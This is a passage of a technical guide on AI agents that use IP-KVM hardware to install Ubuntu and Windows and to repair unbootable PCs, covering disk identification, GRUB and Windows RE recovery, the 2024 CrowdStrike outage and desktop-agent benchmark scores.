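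Linux machines with Secure Boot need new certificates too. fwupd, a Linux program for firmware updates, can install them, and its developers call this generally safe in *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*. They warn that the small memory on the motherboard may not have enough free space. They also warn that a machine shipped with only the new KEK can't take the expired 2011 certificate, so an older Linux installer may not start there while Secure Boot is on. If a distribution can't yet deliver the new certificates itself, they suggest starting a Fedora live USB stick, using it to load the certificates into the firmware, and then installing any distribution whose first boot program has the new signature.

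## Installing an operating system

An installer asks about a dozen questions, and a hardware-level agent can answer most of them wrongly without doing lasting harm. The exception is the choice of disk, because confirming it erases the disk. This section's example is installing Ubuntu Server 26.04 LTS, a current Linux server release, on a physical PC with an IP-KVM that can present a disk image and press the power button. According to Ubuntu's release notes, this version needs at least 1.5 GB of memory and 4 GB of disk, and it can be installed without an internet connection.

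### Getting the installer to start

The agent first checks the installation image. Ubuntu publishes a SHA-256 hash for each release image, a 64-character string that changes if any part of the file changes. The agent runs `sha256sum` on its copy and uses a program to compare the result with the published hash, because a model might overlook a wrong character. If the control device has a shell, it's better to check the copy stored there, since an upload of several gigabytes can fail partway.

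A hash mismatch can mean that the file is damaged or that it is a daily build. Ubuntu's *Operating the server installer* explains that the project also builds images roughly every day, with less testing, and that these won't match the release hash. A match shows only that the file is intact, so the agent still has to check that the file name gives the right version and processor type, which is amd64 for an ordinary PC.

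Next, the control device presents the image to the target. On the PicoKVM, a low-cost IP-KVM, the operator must choose CD/DVD mode or disk mode before mounting an image, according to Luckfox's *Remote OS Installation*, and the device can present only one drive at a time. Ubuntu's image normally boots in either mode, but Microsoft's Windows image normally boots only in CD/DVD mode.

The agent then starts the image once, with the one-time boot menu or the BootNext variable. CI Framework, whose scripts install Red Hat's OpenShift platform on servers, first ejects any image left from an earlier job. It then inserts the new one, sets a one-time boot and turns the server on. This order is worth copying because a forgotten image can have nearly the same name as the new one in the boot menu. The PC should show a GRUB menu with an entry for installing Ubuntu Server, then some lines of text, then a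 list of languages. A login prompt with the old machine's name means the firmware skipped the image.

### The installer's screens

The installer runs in text mode and needs only a keyboard. Tab and the arrow keys move the highlight, Space or Enter selects, and Esc goes back. The order below mostly follows *Screen-by-screen installer walk-through* by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu.

| Screen | Decision | Evidence before moving on | Sign of error |
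|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The owner's choice | Next screen in that language | This screen again after the final restart |
| Installer update | Decline, unless the current version has a known fault | Keyboard screen | A long blank screen after accepting |
| Keyboard | The layout set on the control device | Layout name on the screen | Wrong characters in later fields |
| Network | Automatic address | An address beside the network card | No card in the list, or no address |
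| Proxy | Blank, unless the site uses one | Empty field | Stray characters from an earlier key press |
| Package mirror | The suggested server | A message that the test passed | A failed or endless test |
| Storage | The disk named in the job | Matching serial number | Two similar disks, or unexpected partitions |
| Profile | Machine name, user name, password | Both names correct, letter by letter | A message about the name or password |
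| SSH | Install the OpenSSH server | A mark in the box | An empty box |
| Extra software | None | No marks in the list | A mark beside any item |
| Progress | Wait | New lines in the log | An error message |
| Complete | Restart | A button that offers only a restart | A button that also offers to cancel the update |

The agent should identify each screen by its title instead of counting key presses, because the sequence varies. Some versions also have screens for the type of installation, a paid support subscription or third-party drivers. If the agent accepts the installer update, the installer restarts and returns to the same point, so a blank screen during the restart isn't a crash.

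The profile screen asks for the password twice, which catches a typing mistake in one field. It doesn't catch a wrong keyboard layout, because both fields then contain the same wrong characters. The agent can check the layout first by typing in the field for the user's full name.

Ubuntu's *Basic installation* tells a first-time user to select "Done" on the installer's SSH screen. This is fine for someone sitting at the machine, but a default installation has no open ports, so an agent that follows this advice can't log in to the server over the network. The screen can import the owner's public keys from GitHub or Canonical's Launchpad. Importing a key turns off password logins over SSH by default, so the agent must have the matching private key.

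On the last screen, the installer may still be downloading security updates, and the button at the bottom then cancels the update and reboots. An agent that looks for the word "reboot" will press it too early. The system will probably still start, but without the updates.

### Choosing the disk

Ubuntu's *Configuring storage* explains that "Use an entire disk" replaces any partitions and data on the selected disk. The agent's instructions should therefore identify the disk by size, model and serial number before installation starts. The serial number can come from an inventory, the drive's label, a server's BMC or the old operating system if it still runs.

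The agent should look at the disks in a shell before it touches the storage screen. F2 or Ctrl+Z opens one from the installer. Suppose the job says to install on the Samsung disk with serial number S7KHNU0X100231, and `lsblk -d -o NAME,SIZE,MODEL,SERIAL` prints this:

```
NAME     SIZE MODEL                 SERIAL
sda      3.6T WDC WD40EFPX          WD-WX42D1234567
nvme0n1  1.8T Samsung SSD 990 PRO   S7KHNU0X100231
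nvme1n1  1.8T Samsung SSD 990 PRO   S7KHNU0X100237
```

Size alone rules out the first disk. The 1.8T matches the 2 TB on the label because `lsblk` counts in units of 1,024. The two Samsung disks have the same size and model, and their serial numbers differ only in the last digit, a 1 or a 7, which a vision model could easily confuse in a screenshot.

The agent can have the target compare the serial numbers by typing `lsblk -dno NAME,SERIAL | grep -w S7KHNU0X100231`, which prints a line only if a disk has exactly that number. If the agent mistypes the number, the command almost certainly prints nothing, which is harmless. When the network is up, the agent can also connect to the running installer over SSH, using the instructions in the help menu, and get the whole disk list as text.

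The two disks may swap names at the next restart, so the agent has to pick the disk on the storage screen by its serial number, not by the name `nvme0n1`. The installer usually shows the serial number run together with the model. The agent should also run `lsblk -f` to see what is on the disk. If the job describes a blank disk but the output shows partitions, either the job description or the choice of disk is wrong.

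Serial numbers aren't always available. A hardware RAID controller may present several disks as one disk with its own identifier, and some USB enclosures and virtual machines report no serial number. If the agent can't reliably tell two disks apart, it must stop and ask. Someone on site can unplug the disk that must be preserved. The agent should also stop if no disk has the expected serial number, rather than choose the closest match.

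Choosing the right drive is easier when a machine's drives differ in size. Even so, mortenoh's notes on a server with a 2 TB and a 4 TB drive include a final check that the summary screen shows no partitions on the 4 TB drive. The agent should make the same check on every job. The confirmation box that follows normally starts with "No" highlighted. If the owner requires a person's approval, the agent should wait for it there.

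Canonical says the installation begins in the background once the user confirms the storage choice, so the installer is already writing to the disk while the agent types the machine's name on the next screen. Pressing Esc can't recover the old data.

Two options on the storage screen cause surprises later. The first is disk encryption with a passphrase, which somebody has to type at every start. This is awkward for a remote server. The second is LVM, a flexible way of dividing disks. According to Canonical's *Autoinstall configuration reference manual*, the standard LVM layout gives the main file system only 100 GiB on any disk with more than 200 GiB available, so an agent that finds a 100 GiB file system on a 2 TB disk hasn't necessarily chosen the wrong disk.

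### Restarting and logging in

The installer waits for confirmation before it restarts. It then normally asks the user to remove the installation medium and press Enter, which is when to eject the image. Ejecting it earlier can crash the installer, which is still reading files from it.

After the restart, the target should show a login prompt with the new machine name. On the first start, Ubuntu may print more lines after the prompt, so the screen seems to end in the middle of a log. Pressing Enter brings the prompt back. The extra lines usually include the fingerprints of the machine's SSH keys, which are worth keeping in a screenshot.

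The agent logs in, runs `ip -brief address` to find the machine's network address, and connects to it over SSH. The SSH client shows a key fingerprint on the first connection. If it matches the one on the captured screen, the address belongs to the right machine. If the agent forgot to tick the SSH box, it can install the server with `sudo apt install openssh-server`, as long as the machine has a network connection.

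Three checks remain. `lsblk -o NAME,SERIAL,MOUNTPOINTS` should show the main file system on the disk with the expected serial number. The control device should have no images mounted. Finally, the agent should restart the target once more and log in again, because only a start without the image proves that the machine can start from its own disk.

### What differs on Windows 11

A computer booting from a Windows disc image usually shows "Press any key to boot from CD or DVD" for a few seconds. The agent has to press a key at the first start but not at later restarts, when a keypress would begin Setup again. A program that taps keys on a timer should therefore stop permanently once the first Setup screen appears.

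Windows Setup lists disks by number and size, without serial numbers. Shift+F10 normally opens a command prompt, where `diskpart` can show a disk's model and volumes after `select disk 0` and `detail disk`. These details are enough to recognise a disk that holds someone's files, but not to tell apart two blank disks of the same model. For those, the agent should look for serial numbers in the firmware's disk list or ask someone to disconnect one disk.

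Setup asks about language, product key and partitions, as Windows Central's *How to easily create an unattended answer file for Windows 11* lists them. After the restarts come questions about keyboard, account and privacy. Windows 11 has an SSH server as an optional feature, which the agent can add from PowerShell as an administrator:

```
Add-WindowsCapability -Online -Name OpenSSH.Server~~~~0.0.1.0
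Start-Service sshd
Set-Service -Name sshd -StartupType Automatic
```

### Loops and stalls

Agents most often get stuck in a loop when the computer restarts into the installer because the installation image is still attached. According to Ubuntu, most computers start from a USB stick or DVD automatically. The new system is already on the disk, so the agent only needs to eject the image and restart. However, an agent that sees the language screen may decide that the installation hasn't started and erase the new system by installing again. The controlling program should record the first storage confirmation and refuse a second one without a person's agreement.

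If the installer lists no disks, the cause is usually a missing storage driver or a firmware setting. According to Ubuntu's desktop tutorial, some PCs use Intel's Rapid Storage Technology, which the installer doesn't support, and the user can't continue without turning it off in the firmware menu. Turning it off is fine if Ubuntu will be the only operating system on the PC. If Windows has to stay on another disk, the change may stop Windows from starting, so the agent should ask first.

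Windows Setup has a button for loading a storage driver from another drive. If the control device can present only one drive at a time, the agent can normally switch to the driver image, load the driver, and switch back to the Windows image. Adding the driver to the installation image beforehand avoids the switching.

Ubuntu's installer can continue without a working network card. If the machine's only network card has no driver, the installation finishes, but the system can be reached only through the control device. The agent can then install the driver package from a second disk image.

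Windows 11's first-run screens normally require a network connection and, on most personal PCs, a Microsoft account. If Windows has no driver for the network card, the agent sees an empty list of networks and cannot continue. A USB network adapter that Windows already supports is often the quickest fix. The account screen can also hold up the installation, because Microsoft may send a code to the owner's phone. Before the installation, the owner should decide whether to use a Microsoft account and be reachable for the code, or agree to an answer file that creates a local account.

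### Unattended installation

Administrators have long avoided these screens by giving the installer a file of answers. The main methods differ in how they choose a disk:

| Method | Where the answers come from | How it finds the disk | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu autoinstall | A text file, sent over the network or stored on the installation media | Serial number, model, size or path | An arbitrary pick if several disks match |
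| Kickstart (Fedora, Red Hat) | A text file at an address given at start, or on a drive labelled OEMDRV | Device name or a permanent disk identifier | `clearpart --all` with no disk named clears every disk |
| Windows answer file | `autounattend.xml` on a removable drive | Disk number, starting at 0 | The number doesn't identify a particular disk |
| Network boot | One of the files above | As in that file | Needs a server and network support in the firmware |

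Network boot delivers the installer, but the answers still have to come from somewhere, so it works together with the other three.

Of these methods, the one in Canonical's manual allows the safest disk choice, because a file can require a full serial number and the installation fails if no disk has it. The looser options are much riskier. A storage layout without a match rule goes to the largest disk, which in a file server is probably the one with the data. The manual's own example, `serial: CT*`, accepts any disk whose serial number begins with those letters. The manual also gives two different defaults for a machine that can't reach a package server, cancelling the installation or continuing offline, so it's best to set this explicitly.

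Windows answer files are weaker at choosing the right disk. The `WillWipeDisk` setting in Microsoft's *Disk* can erase a disk, but Microsoft's *DiskID* identifies disks only by number, starting from 0. This works well on a PC with one disk. If there are two, somebody should disconnect the other one or use a script that checks the model first. *Use autounattend.xml files to install Windows 10/11* explains that Windows Setup looks for the answer file in the root folder of each removable drive, so the Windows image doesn't have to change. But if the control device can present only one virtual drive, the file has to go into the image.

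An agent and an answer file also work well together. On Ubuntu, the agent can start the image and add the word `autoinstall` and the file's address to its GRUB entry. The installer then takes its answers for every screen from the file. The `interactive-sections` setting can make the installer stop only at storage, so that the agent or a person makes the one dangerous decision. However, the installer then ignores any instruction to report its progress to a web address.

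Canonical's `shutdown: poweroff` setting turns the machine off when installation finishes. The program controlling the installation detects that the power is off, ejects the installation image and starts the machine. This keeps the image from reinstalling the system at every restart.

An agent can reuse the settings from its first installation in later ones. According to Canonical's *Creating autoinstall configuration*, every Ubuntu installation saves a file for repeating it at `/var/log/installer/autoinstall-user-data`. Before using the file on another machine, the agent would do better to replace the disk's serial number with that of the new machine's disk than to remove it, as a user commenting on Launchpad planned to do. Without a serial number, the installer may pick a disk by size or arbitrarily.

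SUSE is adding an MCP server for AI agents to version 26 of its installer Agama, which openSUSE also uses, according to Linuxiac's *openSUSE’s Agama 26 to Support Fully Automated AI-Driven Linux Installations*. In one mode the agent only prepares the settings and a person starts the installation, while in the other the agent can format disks and restart the machine. Diario TI's *SUSE prepara un instalador de Linux que pueden manejar agentes de IA* adds that the agent gets no shell or partitioning tools, because models may invent device names. Agama rejects a request for an impossible layout, but a valid request for the wrong disk would presumably pass. The announcement included no reliability figures. The feature is off by default, so a hardware-level agent could still be useful for starting the image and enabling the feature.

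### When an agent is worth its cost

An agent that reads installer screens is the wrong tool for installing an operating system on a hundred similar servers. *Building a ‘fake’ RISC-V server to enable datacenter software*, by an engineer working on Canonical's server management program MAAS, explains that such fleets rely on one program that sends commands to a baseboard management controller (BMC) in each server. Once this works, each new installation takes almost no effort.

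In the same article, the engineer wanted MAAS to install an operating system on a small board with a RISC-V processor, which MAAS didn't yet support. The work took three to four weeks and required modified firmware with network boot turned on, a boot loader for that processor, and a BMC built from a microcontroller. That was reasonable for a permanent test machine. For a single installation on one unusual PC, an agent at the screen makes more sense, provided that the firmware shows its menus on the video output.

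Suppose writing and testing an answer file takes two hours, and each machine then needs five minutes of a person's time. If an agent needs 20 minutes of a person's time per machine, for approving the disk and checking the result, the two methods take equal time at eight machines. With fewer machines, the agent takes less of a person's time. It is also the better choice where there's no network boot and nobody on site to carry a USB stick.

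The comparison assumes that the agent succeeds, but there is little evidence on whether it does. TinyPilot lists operating system installation among the uses of its automation licence, and Agnuxo1's *AgentBoot* presents an open-source agent for this job, but neither source gives a success rate. The closest public measurements come from Terminal-Bench's Windows installation tasks, which run in virtual machines.

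#### An illustrative estimate

The table assumes Ubuntu Server on a PC with one known disk, no serious errors, and about ten seconds for each model call, including the wait for the screen to change. All counts are estimates, not measurements.

| Stage | Screens | Model calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the image and start it once | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Installer, up to the storage confirmation | 10 | 27 | 5 |
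| Disk check in the shell | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Profile, SSH and remaining questions | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Copying files and installing updates | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Detach, restart, log in, connect over SSH | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 80 | 30 |

A 1920×1080 screenshot comes to 2,448 tokens under OpenAI's published rule for GPT-6 Astra, which counts 32-pixel squares and multiplies the count by 1.2. If the newer GPT-6.2 models use the same rule, and each call includes the last three screenshots and about 4,700 tokens of instructions and notes, a call takes roughly 12,000 input tokens. An 80-call run would then use about 960,000 input tokens, plus 40,000 output tokens at 500 per call.

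OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The run would cost $7.68 for input and $1.60 for output, or about $9.30. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token, so the same run would cost about $2.30, though the saving would shrink if Sol needed many more calls.

How the program handles old screenshots can affect the cost more than the choice of model. If it sends the whole history with every call, the 80 calls contain 3,240 screenshots in total, or 7.9 million tokens. That is about $63 at Astra's ordinary input price. At the cached input price, which applies when the start of the request hasn't changed, it is about $3, plus a charge for storing the cache. A program that edits the history at every step doesn't get the cached price.

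An agent stuck in a loop can use many times these amounts. OpenAI recommends limits on steps, time or cost for any agent that operates a screen. For this job, 160 calls and 90 minutes would be ample even with a slow disk. An agent that reaches either limit should leave the machine as it is and report the last screen.

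## Repairing a machine that does not start

Reinstalling the operating system will fix most PCs that don't start, but it erases the owner's files and usually the evidence of what went wrong. An agent should therefore start with steps that change nothing and leave the ones it can't undo until last.

### A safe order of steps

1. Save a screenshot before pressing anything, and another ten seconds later to see whether the screen is still changing. A stop code or the last lines of a Linux error disappear at the next restart.
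2. Read the power state and any logs kept outside the disk. A server's BMC has an event log that may already show a failed memory module or power supply.
3. Restart once, taking a screenshot every second. This clears a passing fault, and otherwise shows how far the start gets.
4. Try an earlier boot entry. GRUB normally lists the previous kernel under "Advanced options". On any PC, the one-time boot menu can show whether the firmware has been choosing the wrong disk.
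5. Enter a recovery environment, either the one on the disk or a rescue image from the control device.
6. Mount the disk read-only, read its logs, and copy off any files that nobody has backed up.
7. Repair the one thing that the evidence points to, and note how to reverse the change.
8. Reinstall, but only after the owner confirms that a backup exists or that nothing on the disk matters.

If the restart command times out, the agent should check whether the target restarted before sending it again, since a second command could interrupt a start that was going well. DustinTrap designed kvm-pilot never to resend a power command automatically.

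Starting Windows RE or mounting a Linux file system can write to the disk unexpectedly. Windows RE often runs Startup Repair without asking, which can change boot files. If the disk's contents must be preserved as evidence, booting a rescue image is safer. On Linux, mounting an ext4 file system with only the `ro` option still lets the system finish interrupted writes from its journal, so the agent should use `mount -o ro,noload`.

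### Which part has failed

The point where the start stops narrows the cause a great deal. A change that lets the machine get further usually confirms it.

| Failing part | What the screen shows | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware or mainboard | No logo, or a logo that never goes away and ignores the setup key | A rescue image doesn't start either |
| Boot loader | "No bootable device", a `grub>` prompt, or a Windows screen about missing boot files | Setup lists the disk, and a rescue image can read it |
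| Kernel | The boot menu works, then text ends in "Kernel panic" | The previous kernel starts |
| Driver | Windows crashes or hangs at the spinner; Linux goes black after its first text | Safe mode (Windows with only basic drivers) or `nomodeset` works |
| Disk | "I/O error" lines, very slow loading, or no disk in the firmware's list | The start fails at a different point each time |

A failing disk can look like most other startup faults, because a kernel that the machine can't read fails much like one that is missing. The agent should check the disk from the rescue system before rewriting anything on it. `smartctl -a` prints the drive's own error counts, and `dmesg` shows read errors since the rescue system started. An overall result of "PASSED" from `smartctl` doesn't rule out a failing disk, since drives often fail without ever getting a bad result.

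### A Linux server stopped at a GRUB prompt

Suppose the Ubuntu server from the installation example shows only `grub>` after a power cut. GRUB has started but can't find its menu file. The commands below change nothing on the disk, so the agent can explore freely.

The control device needs its US keyboard layout here, or the brackets will come out wrong. The agent types `set pager=1`, which makes long output pause at each full screen, and then `ls`. The reply might be:

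```
(hd0) (hd0,gpt3) (hd0,gpt2) (hd0,gpt1)
```

The disk in this example has three partitions. The agent lists the files on each one, for example with `ls (hd0,gpt2)/`. With Ubuntu's standard LVM layout, the second partition has a `grub` folder and files whose names begin with `vmlinuz` and `initrd.img`. The command `configfile (hd0,gpt2)/grub/grub.cfg` then opens the normal boot menu, and the agent picks the usual entry. On a system without a separate boot partition, the path is `/boot/grub/grub.cfg`.

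If the menu file is gone but the kernel is there, the agent can start it by hand:

```
set root=(hd0,gpt2)
linux /vmlinuz-<version> root=/dev/mapper/ubuntu--vg-ubuntu--lv ro
initrd /initrd.img-<version>
boot
```

Pressing Tab completes the file names, which is safer than copying a long version number from a picture. The `root=` value above is Ubuntu's default for LVM, and other disk layouts need a different one.

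A `grub rescue>` prompt means that GRUB couldn't load its ordinary commands. The agent then types `set prefix=(hd0,gpt2)/grub`, `insmod normal` and `normal`. If `ls` shows no hard disk, no GRUB command will help, and the agent should look in the firmware's disk list. An "unknown filesystem" error on the boot partition suggests damage. Running `fsck -n` from a rescue image checks for it without making repairs.

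Even after Linux is running again, the next restart will stop at the same prompt unless the agent repairs the boot loader. The failed starts left no logs because Linux never ran, but `journalctl -b -1 -e` shows the end of the log from the last session before the failure. `df -h /boot` shows whether the boot partition is full, and `/var/log/dpkg.log` shows whether the power cut interrupted an update. On Ubuntu and Debian, `sudo grub-install` and `sudo update-grub` then restore the boot loader and its menu. On Fedora with UEFI, the usual fix is to reinstall the boot packages. The repair is complete only when the server has restarted to a login prompt without any key presses.

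### A Windows PC that keeps crashing

In December 2026 Microsoft confirmed that Windows 11 updates issued since late October could clash with PxHlpa64.sys, an old driver for burning discs. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 lockouts being caused by legacy optical disc driver, says Microsoft* lists the signs as repeated restarts, a freeze at the Windows logo, or an unprompted recovery screen. The fault occurs only when the PC has version 3.1.16 or earlier of the driver, which came with programs such as Photoshop Elements 9, and virtualization-based security, a Windows protection feature, is on.

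A hardware-level agent could carry out the workaround:

1. Let the failed starts bring up Windows RE, then choose Troubleshoot, Advanced options and Command Prompt. Type the BitLocker recovery key if the PC asks for it.
2. Run `dir C:\Windows\System32\drivers\PxHlpa64.sys`. If the file isn't there, try D: and E:, because drive letters in Windows RE can differ from the usual ones.
3. Run `ren C:\Windows\System32\drivers\PxHlpa64.sys PxHlpa64.sys.old`, with the letter that worked.
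4. Run `dir` again to confirm the new name, then restart.

Renaming the driver file is better than deleting it, since one command reverses the change and the file stays available for inspection. Once Windows starts, someone still has to update or uninstall the program that installed the driver. Cybernews' *Windows 11 update boot loops tied to old driver* reported that Microsoft expected to release a permanent fix within days.

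Most driver faults have no published workaround, so the agent has to identify the faulty driver itself. The crash screen may show a file name, but that file can belong to a driver that crashed because another driver had corrupted memory. `type C:\Windows\System32\LogFiles\Srt\SrtTrail.txt` prints the results of Startup Repair, which sometimes identify the file at fault. `dism /image:C:\ /get-drivers` lists third-party drivers with their dates, and the newest is a reasonable first suspect. The agent should never rename a storage driver on a guess, because Windows may then be unable to read its disk.

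### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The largest test of this kind of repair came on 18 July 2024, US time, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file for Falcon, its security software, which has a driver that loads early in the Windows start. The file had 21 fields where the software expected 20, so the driver read past the end of its data and Windows crashed, in many cases at every start. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the fault affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

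Microsoft's *KB5042421* gives a short manual repair for PCs that show a blue screen with error 0x50 or 0x7E and then restart continually. The user had to start the PC in safe mode, open a command prompt, go to `C:\Windows\System32\drivers\CrowdStrike`, delete any file matching `C-00000291*.sys` and restart. The instructions begin at the Windows sign-in screen, which a PC in a crash loop may never reach, so an agent would have had to go through the recovery screen.

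Someone had to do this on every machine. Delta's chief executive told CNBC that the airline had reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). At 20 minutes each, that would be about 13,000 hours of work. Once the machines were running, Delta's staff also had to synchronise applications so that they worked together again, Fortune (2024) reported. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that, across all its customers, more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before.

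#### Why the encryption keys slowed everything down

SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, called BitLocker the major hurdle to a quick recovery for many organisations. Starting from a repair disk or opening the recovery command prompt could bring up a request for a 48-digit key, which was different for every PC. The outage itself kept some organisations from getting their keys, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Presumably the servers that stored the keys had crashed too.

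Grant Thornton Australia, an accounting firm, had hundreds of crashed PCs to repair. According to TechSpot, engineer Rob Woltz remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard during start-up. Staff turned the recovery keys into barcodes on a secure server and scanned them at each PC, using scanners that cost about AU$55. Each PC took three to five minutes, compared with 20 minutes for a server repaired by hand. A control device types a recovery key in the same way, without anyone standing at the machine.

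Microsoft released a recovery tool with two options. One started a small repair system, which might need the BitLocker recovery key but no Windows account. The other restarted the PC into safe mode, which needed a local administrator's password but often not the recovery key, because safe mode starts the PC's own Windows and the TPM can release the disk key as usual. PCs that also required a PIN at start-up needed the PIN or the recovery key.

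The tool could produce a disk image as well as a USB stick, so a control device could have presented it as virtual media. Most of the remaining steps also suit a hardware-level agent:

| Step | The agent's part | What people had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the fault | Read the error code and compare with other machines | Confirmation that Falcon was installed |
| Start the recovery tool | Attach the image and choose it for one boot | A tested image, and a policy that allowed USB drives |
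| Unlock the disk | Type the key | The right key for that PC |
| Or sign in to safe mode | Type the password | A local administrator account |
| Delete the file | Type the command and check the result | Approval, once for all machines |
| Restart and check | Watch for the sign-in screen | Nothing |
| Get applications working together | Run checks it has been given | Staff who know the applications |

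Missing equipment would have limited an agent more than its skill. An agent could have worked on servers with remote consoles, many at a time, and on virtual machines. For an office PC with no control device, somebody would first have had to go to the PC and plug one in. In that time, a person with a barcode scanner would have almost finished the repair.

### What exists in 2026

Microsoft has since built several recovery tools into Windows 11, all of which run from Windows RE. When these tools can fix the problem, they cost less than using an agent.

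| Option | Suits | State in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Machine Recovery | A known fault on many PCs | On by default for unmanaged Home and Pro PCs | Microsoft must have published a fix |
| Point-in-time restore | One PC, after a bad update, driver or program | Generally available since June | Needs a restore point from before the fault |
| Cloud rebuild | Windows damaged beyond repair | Rolling out gradually | Erases the system drive |
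| Intel AMT | Business PCs with vPro | Established | Needs setup in advance, and somebody or an agent to do the repair |

Microsoft built Quick Machine Recovery for outages like the one in 2024. According to its documentation page, *Quick machine recovery*, a PC that repeatedly fails to start enters Windows RE, connects to the network, searches Windows Update for a fix, installs it and restarts. If the fix fails, the process repeats. The feature requires Windows 11 24H2, build 26100.4700 or later. According to Patch My PC, it can often work without a typed BitLocker key because Windows RE is part of the trusted start, so the TPM can unlock the disk for it.

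Companies, which the 2024 CrowdStrike outage hit hardest, have to turn on Windows quick machine recovery themselves, because it is off by default on Enterprise and Education editions and on any Pro PC that an organisation manages. It works over a network cable or Wi-Fi with an ordinary WPA or WPA2 password, so an office whose Wi-Fi uses individual logins would need cables. At its 2025 Ignite conference, Microsoft previewed a way for administrators to approve and schedule the fixes that the feature installs. An agent can check the settings with `reagentc.exe /getrecoverysettings`, but the output can include the Wi-Fi password in plain text, which would then appear in the agent's screenshots.

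Quick machine recovery handles only known, widespread problems, according to Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*, so it won't help with a single PC whose owner installed a bad driver. Point-in-time restore is meant for that case. It is available on Home, Pro and Enterprise PCs with version 24H2 or later, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Point-in-Time Restore for Windows 11* (2026). Microsoft's *MC1402092* (2026) says its restore points include the user's own files on the Windows drive. Restoring would lose anything saved there since the restore point, so an agent should copy recent files first. On managed PCs, point-in-time restore is off by default before version 26H2.

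Cloud rebuild downloads a fresh Windows and the PC's drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 can now reinstall itself from the cloud* warns that it removes everything on the system drive, so it belongs at the same point in the repair order as a reinstall. @IT's *【Win11新機能】もうインストールメディアは不要？* describes a screen that offers to remove files or, more slowly, to remove them and sanitise the drive. On a PC with several drives, the agent must also choose between the Windows disk and all disks. Cybernews' *Windows 11 Cloud Rebuild can restore unbootable PCs* notes that sanitising can't be reversed, and an agent should never select it for a repair. The PC must already have the October 2026 preview update, KB5127936, or a later one. KB5127936 also started the crashes with the old disc driver.

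Microsoft's device management service, Intune, can also show administrators that a PC has entered recovery and let them act on it, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft unveils two new Windows 11 recovery tools*. All these tools depend on a working Windows RE, and all except point-in-time restore also need a network connection. When Windows RE is broken too, an agent can still work through AMT or an IP-KVM. It makes sense for a company with vPro laptops to turn on Quick Machine Recovery for common faults and use AMT, with an agent or a technician, for the rest.

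### How repairs go wrong

Agents and technicians can destroy evidence of what caused a fault while trying to fix it. Windows normally keeps only the latest full crash record, in `C:\Windows\MEMORY.DMP`, so each new crash overwrites the previous record. A reinstall removes the logs as well. If anyone might ask later why the machine failed, the agent should copy the logs and crash records to another drive before the first repair.

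An agent that retries failed steps tends to restart the machine repeatedly. On a healthy disk this mostly wastes time, though it can help. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, Microsoft received reports of PCs that recovered after several restarts, probably because they downloaded the corrected file before crashing. On a failing disk, each start adds thousands of reads and writes, and repair tools such as `chkdsk /f` or `fsck` can make matters worse by rewriting damaged areas. The agent should stop restarting at the first read errors. If the files matter, it should copy the whole disk with `ddrescue`, which copies the readable parts first, and attempt repairs only on the copy.

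An agent can also easily fix the symptom and report success too early. On the HP business PCs that fell into BitLocker recovery loops in 2026, entering the correct key started Windows, but the prompt came back at the next restart. Windows Latest's *Not Microsoft, but OEMs are quietly bricking Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reports that administrators had to open each PC's firmware setup and accept the new Secure Boot certificates. An agent that stopped at the first Windows desktop would have missed this. Restarting once more without intervening catches this kind of mistake and takes a few minutes.

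### When the agent must stop and ask

The agent should stop as soon as the disk shows read errors or disappears from the firmware's disk list, unless the owner has already said the data doesn't matter. It should also stop, rather than guess, when it needs a key, PIN or password it hasn't received. It needs a person's approval for that particular machine before any reset, rebuild, repartitioning or reinstall.

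If the same fault returns after a repair, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and another repair based on it is unlikely to work. A ransom note, unfamiliar administrator accounts or deleted logs suggest an attack. The agent should then leave the machine as it is, because a repair could destroy evidence that investigators need.

When several machines fail in the same way within an hour, the agent should report the pattern before repairing any of them. The failures probably share a cause, so a repair that harms one machine could harm the others. Microsoft advised trying its 2024 recovery tool on multiple devices before using it widely. Similarly, a person should check the first few machines an agent repairs before approving the same commands for the rest.

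## How to test whether an agent can do these tasks

Anyone who wants to know how often an agent gets through a setup menu or an installer will probably have to measure it. A benchmark of firmware or recovery work may exist, but the computer-use benchmarks that AI companies usually report start from a working desktop, as did Bigham's informal trials of HIDAgent. The nearest public tests of installation are two Windows tasks written for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and both have problems.

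### What desktop scores can tell

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets 108 long tasks on the desktop of a virtual machine, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, receipts and a bank's website. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. After each run, a program compares the final state of the machine with about 27 checkpoints. These checks produce a partial score, which credits every checkpoint reached, and a completion rate, which counts only tasks with a perfect result.

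The two figures are far apart, and companies tend to advertise the higher one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are partial scores on the subset of tasks that work offline, and the times come from simulations. Snorkel AI, a company that helped to build the benchmark, ran GPT-5.6 Sol separately and got a partial score of 62.7% with only 27.3% of tasks completed, according to Steel, which keeps a list of published results:

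| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed | Who ran it, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with changed tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, offline subset |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not listed | OpenAI, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
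| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's developers |
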